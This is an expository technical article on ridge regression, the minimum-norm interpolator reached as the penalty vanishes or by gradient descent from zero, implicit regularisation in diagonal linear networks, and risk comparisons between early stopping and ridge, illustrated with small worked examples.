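# Ridge regularisation, implicit regularisation and the ridgeless limit in overparameterised models

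## Linear regression with more parameters than data

Ridge regression fits a linear model by adding a penalty on large coefficients to the least-squares criterion. Statisticians devised it for data whose features nearly duplicate one another, and it later became a standard tool for overparameterised models, which have more coefficients than observations. Such a model can fit its training data exactly in infinitely many ways, so something other than the data must determine the coefficients. A ridge penalty can do this, as can the fitting algorithm itself, even without an explicit penalty. As the ridge penalty shrinks to zero, the estimate tends to the exact fit with the smallest coefficients, called the ridgeless limit. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the same coefficients. The ridgeless limit has exact formulas for its test error, so it has become a common test case for studying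 why models with very many parameters can predict well.

### The model and its many exact fits

Suppose there are n observations, each with a vector xᵢ of p features and a response yᵢ. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the example of predicting a patient's best drug dose from the expression levels of thousands of genes, where the genes can far outnumber the patients in the study. The linear model assumes

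yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ,

where β is an unknown vector of p coefficients and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². With one row per observation in an n × p matrix X, this becomes y = Xβ + ε.

A least-squares solution is a vector b that minimises ‖y − Xb‖², the sum of squared residuals. Setting the gradient to zero gives XᵀXb = Xᵀy. If the columns of X are linearly independent, which requires p ≤ n, then XᵀX is invertible and the only solution is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. If p > n, XᵀX is not invertible, and some nonzero vectors v satisfy Xv = 0. Adding any of them to a solution leaves every fitted value unchanged. When the n rows of X are linearly independent (full row rank, the usual case for p > n), some b satisfies Xb = y exactly, and all such vectors form an affine space of dimension p − n, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

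The smallest case has one observation and two features, such as x = (1, 2) and y = 5. Every coefficient vector b with b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). For a new input (1, 0), however, these two vectors predict 5 and 1, and the single observation gives no reason to prefer either. The vector (1, 2) has length √5, the smallest among all the exact fits. An exact fit is called an interpolator, so (1, 2) is the minimum-norm interpolator of this dataset.

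### The ridge estimator

The ridge estimator minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

for some penalty λ > 0. The gradient vanishes when (XᵀX + nλI)b = Xᵀy. For any nonzero vector v, the product vᵀ(XᵀX + nλI)v equals ‖Xv‖² + nλ‖v‖², which is positive, so the matrix has an inverse whatever the sizes of n and p. The solution is therefore unique:

β̂_λ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Many texts leave out the factor 1/n in the objective, and their penalty then corresponds to nλ.

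A rearrangement gives an equivalent formula. The gradient condition also reads nλb = Xᵀ(y − Xb), so b = Xᵀa with a = (y − Xb)/(nλ). Putting b = Xᵀa back into the definition of a gives (XXᵀ + nλI)a = y, and hence

β̂_λ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y.

Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, call this the dual representation and note that practitioners typically use it when p > n. It requires inverting an n × n matrix instead of a p × p one, which takes much less computation for a hundred patients and ten thousand genes. The dual formula also shows that the ridge solution is always a combination of the rows of X, so it lies in a subspace of at most n dimensions. If X has full row rank, the formula is still defined at λ = 0, where XᵀX has no inverse. In the example above, XXᵀ = 5, so the ridge estimate is (1, 2) · 5/(5 + λ), which is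 roughly (0.83, 1.67) at λ = 1 and approaches (1, 2) as λ falls to zero.

The singular value decomposition shows what the penalty does direction by direction. It consists of orthonormal directions vⱼ in the space of coefficients, orthonormal directions uⱼ in the space of responses, and numbers dⱼ ≥ 0, the singular values, with Xvⱼ = dⱼuⱼ. In these terms, as Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, sets out,

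β̂_λ = Σⱼ [dⱼ/(dⱼ² + nλ)] (uⱼᵀy) vⱼ,

with the sum over the nonzero singular values. Without a penalty the factor in brackets is 1/dⱼ, and a tiny singular value turns a little noise in y into a huge coefficient. The penalty multiplies each unpenalised term by dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + nλ). A direction with dⱼ² = nλ keeps half its size. One with dⱼ² a hundred times larger keeps 99 per cent, and one with dⱼ² a hundred times smaller keeps about 1 per cent.

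Ridge regression was originally meant to control the effect of small singular values. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, studied regression with strongly correlated features and credited the estimator to a 1962 suggestion by Hoerl. They started from the average squared distance between the least-squares estimate and β, which is σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of XᵀX, so a single eigenvalue of 0.01 contributes 100σ². Their main theorem is that some positive penalty always gives a smaller average squared distance than least squares. This holds because, at zero penalty, the variance of the estimate is decreasing in the penalty while the squared bias has zero slope. However, the size of penalty that helps depends on the unknown β, and the theorem requires X to have rank p, so it covers only p ≤ n.

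The name comes from "ridge analysis", Hoerl's 1959 technique for examining quadratic response surfaces. Hoerl and Kennard saw a mathematical similarity between the two methods. Draper (1963) gave a simpler derivation of ridge analysis in *"Ridge Analysis" of Response Surfaces*. Meanwhile, in the Soviet Union, Tikhonov (1963) studied equations whose solutions are not unique or change wildly with small changes in the data in *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization*, and *On incorrect problems of linear algebra* (1965) covered linear systems. Numerical analysts still call the method Tikhonov regularisation.

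### Error on new data

Hoerl and Kennard's theorem concerns error in the coefficients, but prediction depends on the error at a new input x₀ from the same distribution as the training inputs. Suppose the features have mean zero, and let Σ be their population covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues s₁ ≥ … ≥ s_p are the variances of the features along the principal directions of the distribution. The sample counterpart is Σ̂ = XᵀX/n, whose nonzero eigenvalues are dⱼ²/n. Dividing by n in the ridge objective puts λ on the scale of these eigenvalues, since the shrinkage factor dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + nλ) equals (dⱼ²/n)/(dⱼ²/n + λ).

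When there are many more observations than features, the sample covariance Σ̂ is close to the population covariance Σ. When p > n, Σ̂ cannot be close to Σ because it has at most n nonzero eigenvalues. For example, with 1,000 uncorrelated features of variance 1 and 500 observations, every eigenvalue of Σ is 1, but at least 500 eigenvalues of Σ̂ are zero and the other 500 average about 2. Much of the theory of overparameterised regression deals with this mismatch.

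The excess risk of an estimate β̂ is its expected squared prediction error beyond the noise that no method can remove:

R = E[(x₀ᵀβ̂ − x₀ᵀβ)² | X] = E[(β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β) | X].

Adding σ² gives the full test error. The expectation runs over the noise and the new input, with the training inputs X held at their realised values. Writing β̄ for the average of β̂ over the noise, the excess risk splits into a squared bias and a variance,

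R = (β̄ − β)ᵀΣ(β̄ − β) + tr[Σ Cov(β̂ | X)],

because the cross term averages to zero. For ridge, substituting y = Xβ + ε into the formula for β̂_λ gives

β̄ − β = −λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β and Cov(β̂_λ | X) = (σ²/n)(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹.

A larger λ lowers the variance but moves the average coefficients further from β, a trade-off that is often worthwhile. In a simulation by Hastie with 100 observations and 54 features, the least-squares coefficients were "wild but unbiased", and ridge coefficients with a suitable penalty were much closer to the true values.

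As λ goes to zero, the bias disappears when p ≤ n and X has full column rank, but not when p > n. The component of β in the null space of X has no effect on the training responses, and the minimum-norm interpolator sets this component of its estimate to zero. Hastie and colleagues give the bias term at λ = 0 as βᵀΠΣΠβ, where Π is the projection onto the null space of X, and the variance as (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂⁺Σ), where Σ̂⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ̂. The error in the ridgeless limit therefore includes both lost signal in the directions that the training inputs miss and noise in the directions that they cover.

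Classical statistics often used another measure of error, the error for fresh responses at the same inputs x₁, …, xₙ. This measure replaces Σ by Σ̂ in the formula for excess risk. The change matters a great deal once p exceeds n, because Σ̂ is zero in the directions that the training inputs miss, so errors in those directions don't count. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, work out the consequence for interpolators. The fitted values of any interpolator are the old responses themselves. A fresh response at the same input differs from the old one by the difference between two independent noise terms, so the expected squared error is 2σ² and the excess is exactly σ², however large n is. In the two-feature example, (5, 0) and (1, 2) are equally good by this measure, but not when the new inputs are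 random. With random inputs, the excess error of some interpolators tends to zero as n grows. The two measures roughly agree for smooth functions of a few features, so the older one caused little trouble in the problems where statisticians first used it.

### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Regularisation is anything that favours some solutions over others for reasons other than their fit to the training data. It is explicit when it is a penalty in the objective, such as λ‖b‖² in ridge regression. Other forms tend to be called implicit regularisation, a term that covers two different things.

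Implicit regularisation by the algorithm comes from the starting point, the step size and when the algorithm stops. The standard example is gradient descent on plain least squares with p > n, where the starting point determines which of the infinitely many interpolators it approaches. If it stops early, it returns a vector that does not yet fit the data exactly. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) distinguishes the choice of limit point from early stopping, because much of the literature studies only the limit point, while early stopping concerns a finite number of steps. Stark and Steinberger use "implicit regularization" to mean early stopping. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) also uses the term in its algorithmic sense, and its subtitle states that implicit regularisation dominates explicit regularisation.

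Implicit regularisation by the spectrum comes from the features, so it occurs even when one solves the equations directly, without an iterative algorithm. The clearest illustration is a result of Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), which *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty* (2023) restates. If we append to X a block Z of q columns of pure noise, with independent entries of mean zero and variance v, then by the dual formula with λ = 0, the minimum-norm interpolator for the enlarged matrix has coefficients Xᵀ(XXᵀ + ZZᵀ)⁻¹y on the original features. When q is much larger than n, ZZᵀ is close to qvI, so these coefficients are nearly Xᵀ(XXᵀ + qvI)⁻¹y. The latter expression is the ridge estimator with nλ = qv, although nobody imposed a penalty. In real data, a long tail of low-variance directions can have the same effect without artificial columns. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted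 ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, call this effect "the implicit regularization of overparameterization".

The term "implicit regularisation" can cause confusion because it refers both to regularisation by the algorithm and to regularisation from the spectrum of the features. Changing the stopping time of gradient descent alters the first but does not change the spectrum. A claim that implicit regularisation works better than a ridge penalty, or makes one unnecessary, can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other.

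### The puzzle

Textbooks warn against fitting large models without regularisation. Bandeira and colleagues list unregularised linear regression with p > n among their examples of overfitting, and Hastie calls regularisation "essential" when p is far larger than n, with a penalty that needs careful tuning. The singular-value formula shows why, since an unpenalised fit divides the noise by every small dⱼ. Yet practitioners routinely train neural networks with more parameters than observations until the training error is zero, and the networks predict well on new data. Hastie and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Zhang and others in which such networks fitted even random labels perfectly, so their good predictions cannot be due to an inability to fit noise. The same conflict arises in linear regression, where the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator can fall again as p grows past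 n, a pattern called double descent. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) describes overparameterised problems in which the best ridge penalty is zero or even negative.

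## How a vanishing penalty and gradient descent reach the same solution

Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty and gradient descent started from zero both converge to the minimum-norm interpolator, for the same geometric reason. The space of coefficient vectors splits into the row space of X, which contains every combination Xᵀa of the data vectors, and the null space, which contains every v with Xv = 0. These are perpendicular because vᵀXᵀa = (Xv)ᵀa = 0. Neither method creates a component in the null space, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the only exact fit without one.

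One data point, x = (2, 1) with y = 5, is enough to follow each step. It is the earlier example with its two features swapped. The row space is the line through (2, 1), and the null space is the line through (1, −2). The exact fits are the points with 2b₁ + b₂ = 5, which form a line parallel to the null space that crosses the row space at (2, 1).

### The only solution in the row space

Suppose b* is a least-squares solution in the row space and b is any other least-squares solution. Both satisfy XᵀXb = Xᵀy, so their difference w = b − b* satisfies XᵀXw = 0. Then ‖Xw‖² = wᵀXᵀXw = 0, which puts w in the null space, perpendicular to b*. By Pythagoras,

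‖b‖² = ‖b*‖² + ‖w‖².

So b is longer than b*. It also cannot lie in the row space, because w would then lie in both spaces and be perpendicular to itself, which is impossible for a nonzero vector. In the example, (1.6, 1.8) is the sum of the perpendicular vectors (2, 1) and (−0.4, 0.8), so its squared length is 5 + 0.8 = 5.8.

It remains to show that each procedure reaches a least-squares solution in the row space.

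### Ridge as the penalty vanishes

In the singular-value formula for ridge, the coefficient along vⱼ is uⱼᵀy times dⱼ/(dⱼ² + nλ). As λ falls to zero, this factor tends to 1/dⱼ, so the estimate tends to Σⱼ (1/dⱼ)(uⱼᵀy)vⱼ, summed over the nonzero singular values. This limit is X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, equal to Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ when X has full row rank. The limit lies in the row space because the vectors vⱼ in the sum span that space. It is also a least-squares solution, because the term nλβ̂_λ in the ridge equation (XᵀX + nλI)β̂_λ = Xᵀy tends to zero. The limit is therefore b*.

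In the example the ridge estimate is (10, 5)/(5 + λ), which is about (1.96, 0.98) at λ = 0.1.

For the ridge estimate to be close to b* in every direction, λ must be small compared with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂, which depends on the data.

A shorter argument explains why the limit is the shortest fit without using any matrix formula. At an interpolator b the ridge objective equals λ‖b‖², since the residuals are zero. The ridge estimate minimises the objective, so its own value is no larger:

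(1/n)‖y − Xβ̂_λ‖² + λ‖β̂_λ‖² ≤ λ‖b‖².

Both terms on the left are non-negative, so β̂_λ is never longer than the shortest interpolator, and its mean squared residual is at most λ‖b‖², which goes to zero as λ does.

### Gradient descent from zero

Half the least-squares objective, (1/2n)‖y − Xb‖², has the same minimisers and a tidier gradient. With step size η, gradient descent on it computes

b_{k+1} = b_k + (η/n)Xᵀ(y − Xb_k).

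Each update is Xᵀ times a vector, so it lies in the row space of X. If b₀ = 0, every later iterate does too. Hastie and colleagues use this fact to identify the limit, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the row-space argument as "the whole proof idea" for the continuous-time version.

The iterates must also converge. Since Xᵀy = XᵀXb*, subtracting b* from both sides of the update gives

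b_{k+1} − b* = (I − ηΣ̂)(b_k − b*).

Each step therefore multiplies the error along vⱼ by 1 − ηdⱼ²/n. For every dⱼ > 0, this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1 if 0 < η < 2n/d₁², where d₁ is the largest singular value. The initial error −b* has components only along these vⱼ, so the iterates converge to b*.

In the example, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 5η. A step size of 0.1 halves the error each time, so the iterates (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.75), (1.75, 0.875) and so on approach (2, 1). At η = 0.4 the factor is −1, so the iterates alternate between (0, 0) and (4, 2) forever, and with any larger step size they diverge.

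### What remains of the starting point

If gradient descent starts at an arbitrary vector θ, the error equation still holds. Σ̂ is zero on the null space, so the factor there is exactly 1 and that part of θ never changes. Stark and Steinberger give the limit as b* + Pθ, where P is the projection onto the null space.

If gradient descent starts from θ = (0, 1) in the example, the row-space part of θ is (0.4, 0.2) and the null-space part is (−0.4, 0.8). Gradient descent changes the row-space part to (2, 1) and leaves the null-space part unchanged, so it ends at (1.6, 1.8). This fits the data point as well as (2, 1) does, but for a new input (0, 1) it predicts 1.8 instead of 1.

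Gradient descent converges to the interpolator closest to its starting point. In the example, (1.6, 1.8) is at distance 1.79 from the start (0, 1), whereas (2, 1) is at distance 2. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove this in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, including for step sizes that change during training. Summing the updates shows that the limit minus the start equals Xᵀ times a weighted sum of the residuals at each step. This is the Lagrange condition for minimising ‖b − θ‖² subject to Xb = y, where θ is the starting point and the weighted sum is the multiplier. Starting at θ = 0 gives the minimum-norm interpolator.

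Gradient descent can therefore converge to any interpolator, given the right starting point. For instance, starting at (−2, 4) leads to (0, 5). *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) also observes that the starting point can steer gradient descent to a predetermined solution.

The leftover Pθ affects prediction. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the entries of θ are independent of the data, with mean zero and variance v. Then starting from θ instead of zero adds (p − n)v to the expected excess risk, because the null space has p − n dimensions and training doesn't change the component of θ there. With 1,000 features, 500 observations and v = 0.01, this adds 5. However, a starting point that already resembles β, perhaps from training on a related problem, can predict better than starting from zero, because the null-space error is P(θ − β) instead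 of −Pβ.

### The order of the two limits

A positive penalty changes this picture however small it is. The ridge objective has a single minimiser, and the update factor becomes 1 − η(dⱼ²/n + λ) in the row space and 1 − ηλ in the null space. Stark and Steinberger note that for 0 < η < 2/(d₁²/n + λ) all of these lie strictly between −1 and 1. Gradient descent then converges to β̂_λ from any start. Writing b_λ(t) for the coefficients after training time t with penalty λ, the two orders give

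- training to convergence, then λ → 0: b*, which is (2, 1) in the example;
- λ → 0, then training to convergence: b* + Pθ, which is (1.6, 1.8) from the start (0, 1).

The two solutions agree only if Pθ = 0. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) analyse gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimal steps) under a small penalty. In the row space the error decays at rate dⱼ²/n + λ, while in the null space the starting component decays only as exp(−λt). In the example with λ = 0.01, the coefficients move from (0, 1) to about (1.60, 1.78) by t = 2, close to the unpenalised limit. They are near (1.85, 1.29) at t = 100 and near (1.99, 1.00) at t = 500. The fitted value stays within about 0.01 of 5 from t = 2 onwards, so the slow movement has almost no effect on the training error.

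If λ shrinks and t grows so that λt tends to a constant c, the limit is b* + e^(−c)Pθ. Depending on c, this can be any point strictly between the two answers, so a small penalty and long training do not determine the solution by themselves. In discrete gradient descent with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the error in the example's data direction halves at every step, but the null-space component takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

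Boursier and colleagues prove a similar two-stage pattern for a broad class of smooth losses. Training first follows the unpenalised path to a set of minimisers, then, at times of order 1/λ, drifts along that set towards smaller norm. They suggest this explains grokking, in which a model fits its training data early but its test error falls only much later. For linear regression, they expect the second stage to improve prediction because it ends at the minimum-norm solution. This is reasonable for a large random starting point but fails when the starting point's null-space component is close to that of β.

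### When the two routes agree

Unpenalised gradient descent converges to the ridgeless limit if the loss is squared error, the starting point lies in the row space, the step size is stable, and training acts directly on the coefficients b. The starting point is usually zero, but any linear combination of the data vectors also works. The result holds even when no exact fit exists; both methods then give the least-squares solution with the smallest norm.

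The argument does not require squared loss. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) considers any loss that is minimised only when the prediction equals the response, such as the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large residuals. The gradient of such a loss is still a combination of data vectors, so gradient descent that fits the data still ends at the interpolator nearest its start. The same is true if each step uses a random subset of the observations, or if the algorithm adds momentum and starts from zero. The comparison argument for ridge also works for these losses, since it used only the fact that an exact fit has zero loss.

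Logistic loss is different because it has no finite minimiser on separable classes. The coefficients grow without bound, but their direction converges to that of the separator with the largest margin.

Even with squared loss, other algorithms can reach a different solution from the one a vanishing penalty gives. Coordinate descent changes only the coefficient with the largest gradient entry at each step. In the example, the gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so the algorithm changes only b₁ and ends at (2.5, 0). Gunasekar and colleagues show that for steepest descent in a general norm, the limit can depend on the step size and need not be the interpolator closest to the starting point in that norm.

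### A failure: the diagonal linear network

The last condition, training directly on b, can fail without any change to the functions that the model represents. A diagonal linear network of depth two writes each coefficient as

bᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

and runs gradient descent on the weights u and v. Any b is still available, and predictions are still linear in x. Starting all the weights at the same value α > 0 gives b = 0, the same initial predictor as before.

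For one data point the path has a simple formula. Let r be the residual y − xᵀb. Gradient flow on r²/2 gives duᵢ/dt = 2rxᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −2rxᵢvᵢ. Each weight therefore grows or shrinks exponentially, and

bᵢ = 2α² sinh(4xᵢR),

where R is the integral of the residual over time. If α is large, a small R is enough to fit the data. Since sinh z is close to z for small z, the coefficients are then nearly proportional to x, which is the row-space solution again. If α is small, R has to be large, and the exponential growth of sinh makes the coefficient with the largest xᵢ dominate.

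| Starting weight α | Limit for x = (2, 1), y = 5 | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.00, 1.00) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (2.04, 0.92) | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | (2.42, 0.16) | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | (2.49, 0.02) | 2.51 |

The limit as α → 0 is (2.5, 0), the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, or ℓ₁ norm. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, prove the general result. When gradient flow fits the data, it reaches the interpolator that minimises Σᵢ q(bᵢ/α²), with

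q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

This function is close to z²/4 near zero and grows like |z| log|z| far from it, so a large initialisation leads towards the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm and a small one towards the solution with the smallest ℓ₁ norm. The difference matters in their sparse regression problem with Gaussian features, where only r of the p true coefficients are nonzero. The ℓ₁ solution can predict well with on the order of r log p observations, whereas the minimum-Euclidean-norm solution needs on the order of p.

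How small the start must be matters in practice, and Woodworth and colleagues' bound requires an exponentially small α. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, later found the exact rate when the ℓ₁ solution is unique. The distance to it shrinks in proportion to (α²)^(1−ϱ), where ϱ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. Moving away from the ℓ₁ solution along the null space lowers the total absolute value of its nonzero coefficients by some amount and raises that of the others, and ϱ is the largest possible ratio of the fall to the rise. In the example, moving from (2.5, 0) along (−1, 2) lowers the first coefficient by 1 and raises the second by 2, so ϱ = 1/2 and the distance is proportional to α, consistent with the table. In Matt and Stöger's experiments with noisy data, ϱ was close to 1, which makes convergence very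 slow at depth two. At depth three or more, the distance is proportional to the starting scale, whatever ϱ is.

*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) points out that the relative sizes of the starting weights also affect the solution. If they go to zero at different rates, the limit minimises a weighted ℓ₁ norm. For example, if the weights for b₁ start at ε³ and those for b₂ start at ε, the solution as ε → 0 is (0, 5), which has the largest ℓ₁ norm of any exact fit with non-negative coefficients. Step size also affects the solution in diagonal networks, though not in the plain linear model. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut show that gradient descent on a diagonal network converges to the solution that gradient flow would reach from a slightly different start, with a discrepancy at most proportional to the largest step.

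An explicit penalty can also lead to the ℓ₁ solution if it acts on the weights. For a given bᵢ, uᵢ² + vᵢ² is smallest when one of the two weights is zero, and it then equals |bᵢ|. A vanishing penalty on ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² therefore selects (2.5, 0), whereas a vanishing ridge penalty on b selects (2, 1). Boursier and colleagues trained such a network on 12 data points from a random start, with a penalty of 10⁻⁴, and it eventually reached the minimum-ℓ₁ fit. Their theorem does not guarantee this outcome because it excludes points where some weights are zero, as they are in sparse solutions.

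## Why the two are hard to compare before the limit

In practice people choose a positive penalty or stop training after a finite time, so each method returns a shrunken version of the minimum-norm interpolator b*. The two kinds of shrinkage are easy to compare on the training inputs with a few lines of algebra, but the result can reverse on new data.

### Two filters on the same eigenvalues

Let s be an eigenvalue of the sample covariance Σ̂. Along the corresponding eigenvector, gradient flow closes the gap to b* at rate s, so if it starts at zero, it reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of b* by time t. Ridge reaches a fraction s/(s + λ).

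Functions like these are called spectral filters. Cheng (2026), in *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters*, describes a filter by the fraction ψ(s) that it leaves unlearned, which is λ/(s + λ) for ridge and exp(−ts) for gradient flow. For k steps of ordinary gradient descent with step size η, ψ(s) is (1 − ηs)ᵏ, which is close to exp(−ts) at t = ηk if ηs is small. Principal component regression is also a spectral filter. It discards every direction with s below a threshold and leaves the others unshrunk.

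The usual way to match the two methods is to set t = 1/λ.

| Eigenvalue s | Ridge keeps | Gradient flow keeps | Ridge leaves | Gradient flow leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1λ | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.909 | 0.905 |
| λ | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 10λ | 0.909 | 0.99995 | 0.091 | 0.00005 |

An identity explains both the matching and the gap in the last row:

λ/(s + λ) = ∫₀^∞ λ exp(−λt) exp(−ts) dt.

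If gradient flow is stopped at a random time, exponentially distributed with mean 1/λ, the average of the resulting coefficient vectors is exactly the ridge estimate with penalty λ. Some of those times are very short, which is why ridge leaves 9 per cent of a direction unfitted when gradient flow, stopped at the mean time, has fitted it almost completely.

No choice of λ as a function of t makes the ridge and gradient-flow filters agree at every eigenvalue. To leave the same fraction unfitted at eigenvalue s, the ridge penalty would have to be s/(exp(ts) − 1), which depends on s. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show that gradient flow at time t solves a penalised least-squares problem with this penalty in each eigendirection. At t = 1 the penalty is about 0.95 for s = 0.1, 0.58 for s = 1 and 0.0005 for s = 10. Early stopping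 is therefore equivalent to a quadratic penalty that almost vanishes on the high-variance directions of the sample. This penalty cannot be specified in advance because it depends on the training inputs.

### Test error involves a second matrix

Averaged over the noise, both methods estimate β minus an unlearned part ψ(Σ̂)β. Here ψ(Σ̂) is the matrix with the eigenvectors of Σ̂ and the eigenvalues ψ(s). Gradient flow at t = 1/λ leaves less than ridge in every direction with s > 0, because exp(x) > 1 + x for positive x. This suggests that its bias should be smaller too. The squared bias on new data, however, is

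βᵀψ(Σ̂) Σ ψ(Σ̂)β,

with the population covariance Σ in the middle.

If Σ and Σ̂ have the same eigenvectors, they commute, and the squared bias is a sum of non-negative terms, one per direction. Gradient flow then has a smaller bias than ridge. If the eigenvectors differ, the sum also contains cross terms between directions, which can be negative.

Two observations are enough for a reversal. With inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), Σ̂ is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, so the features are uncorrelated in the sample. Suppose that in the population both features have variance 1 and correlation −0.9, and let β = (1, 1) and λ = t = 1.

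| | Unlearned part of β | Squared bias if Σ = I | Squared bias at correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.556 | 0.156 |
| Gradient flow | (0.14, 0.61) | 0.386 | 0.238 |

At a new input, the two features nearly always have opposite signs and similar sizes, so errors in their coefficients cancel in the prediction, and they cancel best when they are equal. Gradient flow removes most of the error in the first coefficient but little of the error in the second, which leaves a gap of 0.47 between the two errors. Ridge leaves more error in each coefficient, but the gap is only 0.33.

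Gradient flow keeps more of each direction than ridge does, so it also keeps more of the noise. Its variance is 0.68σ²/n, against 0.44σ²/n for ridge. At these settings, ridge has the lower risk at every noise level.

With only two features the effect would fade in a larger sample, but when p > n the mismatch between Σ̂ and Σ remains.

### Averaging over the direction of β

The cross terms disappear on average if β has no preferred direction. Under an isotropic prior, β is random with mean zero and E[ββᵀ] = (r²/p)I, where r² is the expected squared length of β. The squared bias is a number, so it equals its own trace, and cyclic reordering gives

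E[βᵀψ(Σ̂)Σψ(Σ̂)β] = tr(Σψ(Σ̂) E[ββᵀ] ψ(Σ̂)) = (r²/p) tr(Σψ(Σ̂)²).

Σ now multiplies a single function of Σ̂. If that function has eigenvalues a_j and eigenvectors v_j, the trace is ∑ⱼ a_j v_jᵀΣv_j, where the weights v_jᵀΣv_j are never negative. A method that is better at every eigenvalue of Σ̂ is therefore better overall, whatever Σ is.

In the two-observation example, giving β = (1, 1) and β = (1, −1) equal probability produces the same average. For β = (1, −1), the coefficient errors add instead of cancelling, and the squared bias is 0.956 for ridge and 0.534 for gradient flow. Averaging over the two vectors gives 0.556 for ridge and 0.386 for gradient flow, exactly the values for Σ = I.

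The variance already has this trace form for every β. Writing λ* = σ²p/(r²n), the expected excess risk of any filter is

(σ²/n) tr{Σ[ψ(Σ̂)²/λ* + Σ̂⁺(I − ψ(Σ̂))²]},

so the contribution of a direction with eigenvalue s > 0 is proportional to

ψ²/λ* + (1 − ψ)²/s.

In a null direction both methods have ψ = 1 and fit no noise, so their contributions are identical.

### The 1.69 bound

Ali and colleagues use this to bound the risk of gradient flow at t = 1/λ by a multiple of the risk of ridge. Let x = s/λ, which is also ts. Ridge then leaves 1/(1 + x) and keeps x/(1 + x), while gradient flow leaves exp(−x) and keeps 1 − exp(−x). The proof needs two facts for x > 0:

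- exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x);
- 1 − exp(−x) ≤ 1.2985 · x/(1 + x).

For the second, they maximise the ratio of the two kept fractions numerically. The peak is near x = 1.8. Squaring both inequalities shows that the bias term for gradient flow is no larger than the ridge term, and that the noise term is at most 1.6862 times as large. The whole contribution of each direction is therefore at most 1.6862 times that of ridge. Adding the directions with their non-negative weights gives

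risk of gradient flow at time 1/λ ≤ 1.6862 × risk of ridge at penalty λ.

The factor comes entirely from noise. The ratio could get close to it only if noise dominated the risk and the relevant eigenvalues were near 1.8λ. In a simulation by Ali and colleagues with 500 observations and 1,000 uncorrelated Gaussian features, the largest ratio along the whole path was about 1.22.

The bound holds for every fixed β, without a prior, under two other measures of error. Measuring error in the coefficients replaces Σ with the identity matrix, and measuring it at the training inputs replaces Σ with Σ̂. Both matrices commute with Σ̂, so there are no cross terms. The proof fails for prediction at new inputs with a fixed β, and Ali and colleagues remark that it is "not clear to us" whether the result still holds.

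The bound does not hold if Σ and Σ̂ can be any pair of covariance matrices. For example, with the same two observations as above, β = (2, 1) and a population correlation of −1, the unlearned part for ridge is (0.67, 0.67). The effects of its two components cancel, so the bias is zero. For gradient flow the unlearned part is (0.27, 0.61), which gives a squared bias of 0.113. As the noise level falls to zero, ridge's risk also goes to zero, so the ratio of gradient flow's risk to ridge's grows without limit. A general bound therefore has to use the fact that Σ̂ comes from a sample from a population with covariance Σ, as *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* does under extra assumptions on the inputs.

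### Matched settings and tuned settings

The rule t = 1/λ for matching gradient flow to ridge is only a convention. In the example with correlation −0.9, doubling the training time to t = 2 lowers the squared bias to 0.124, below ridge's 0.156 at λ = 1, but raises the variance of gradient flow. In their simulation, Ali and colleagues also matched the two estimates by their length ‖b‖. This reduced the largest ratio of risks from about 1.22 to 1.005, so most of the difference came from the matching rule.

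One can instead tune each method separately and compare the best results. Under the isotropic prior, the expression ψ²/λ* + (1 − ψ)²/s is a quadratic in ψ with its minimum at ψ = λ*/(s + λ*). This is the ridge filter with penalty λ*, and the same penalty is best for every s. Gradient flow leaves that fraction at time

t = log(1 + s/λ*)/s,

which is different for every eigenvalue. With λ* = 1, the best stopping time is 0.81 for s = 0.5 and 0.55 for s = 2. A single stopping time has to be a compromise, and Ali and colleagues found the best one difficult to derive.

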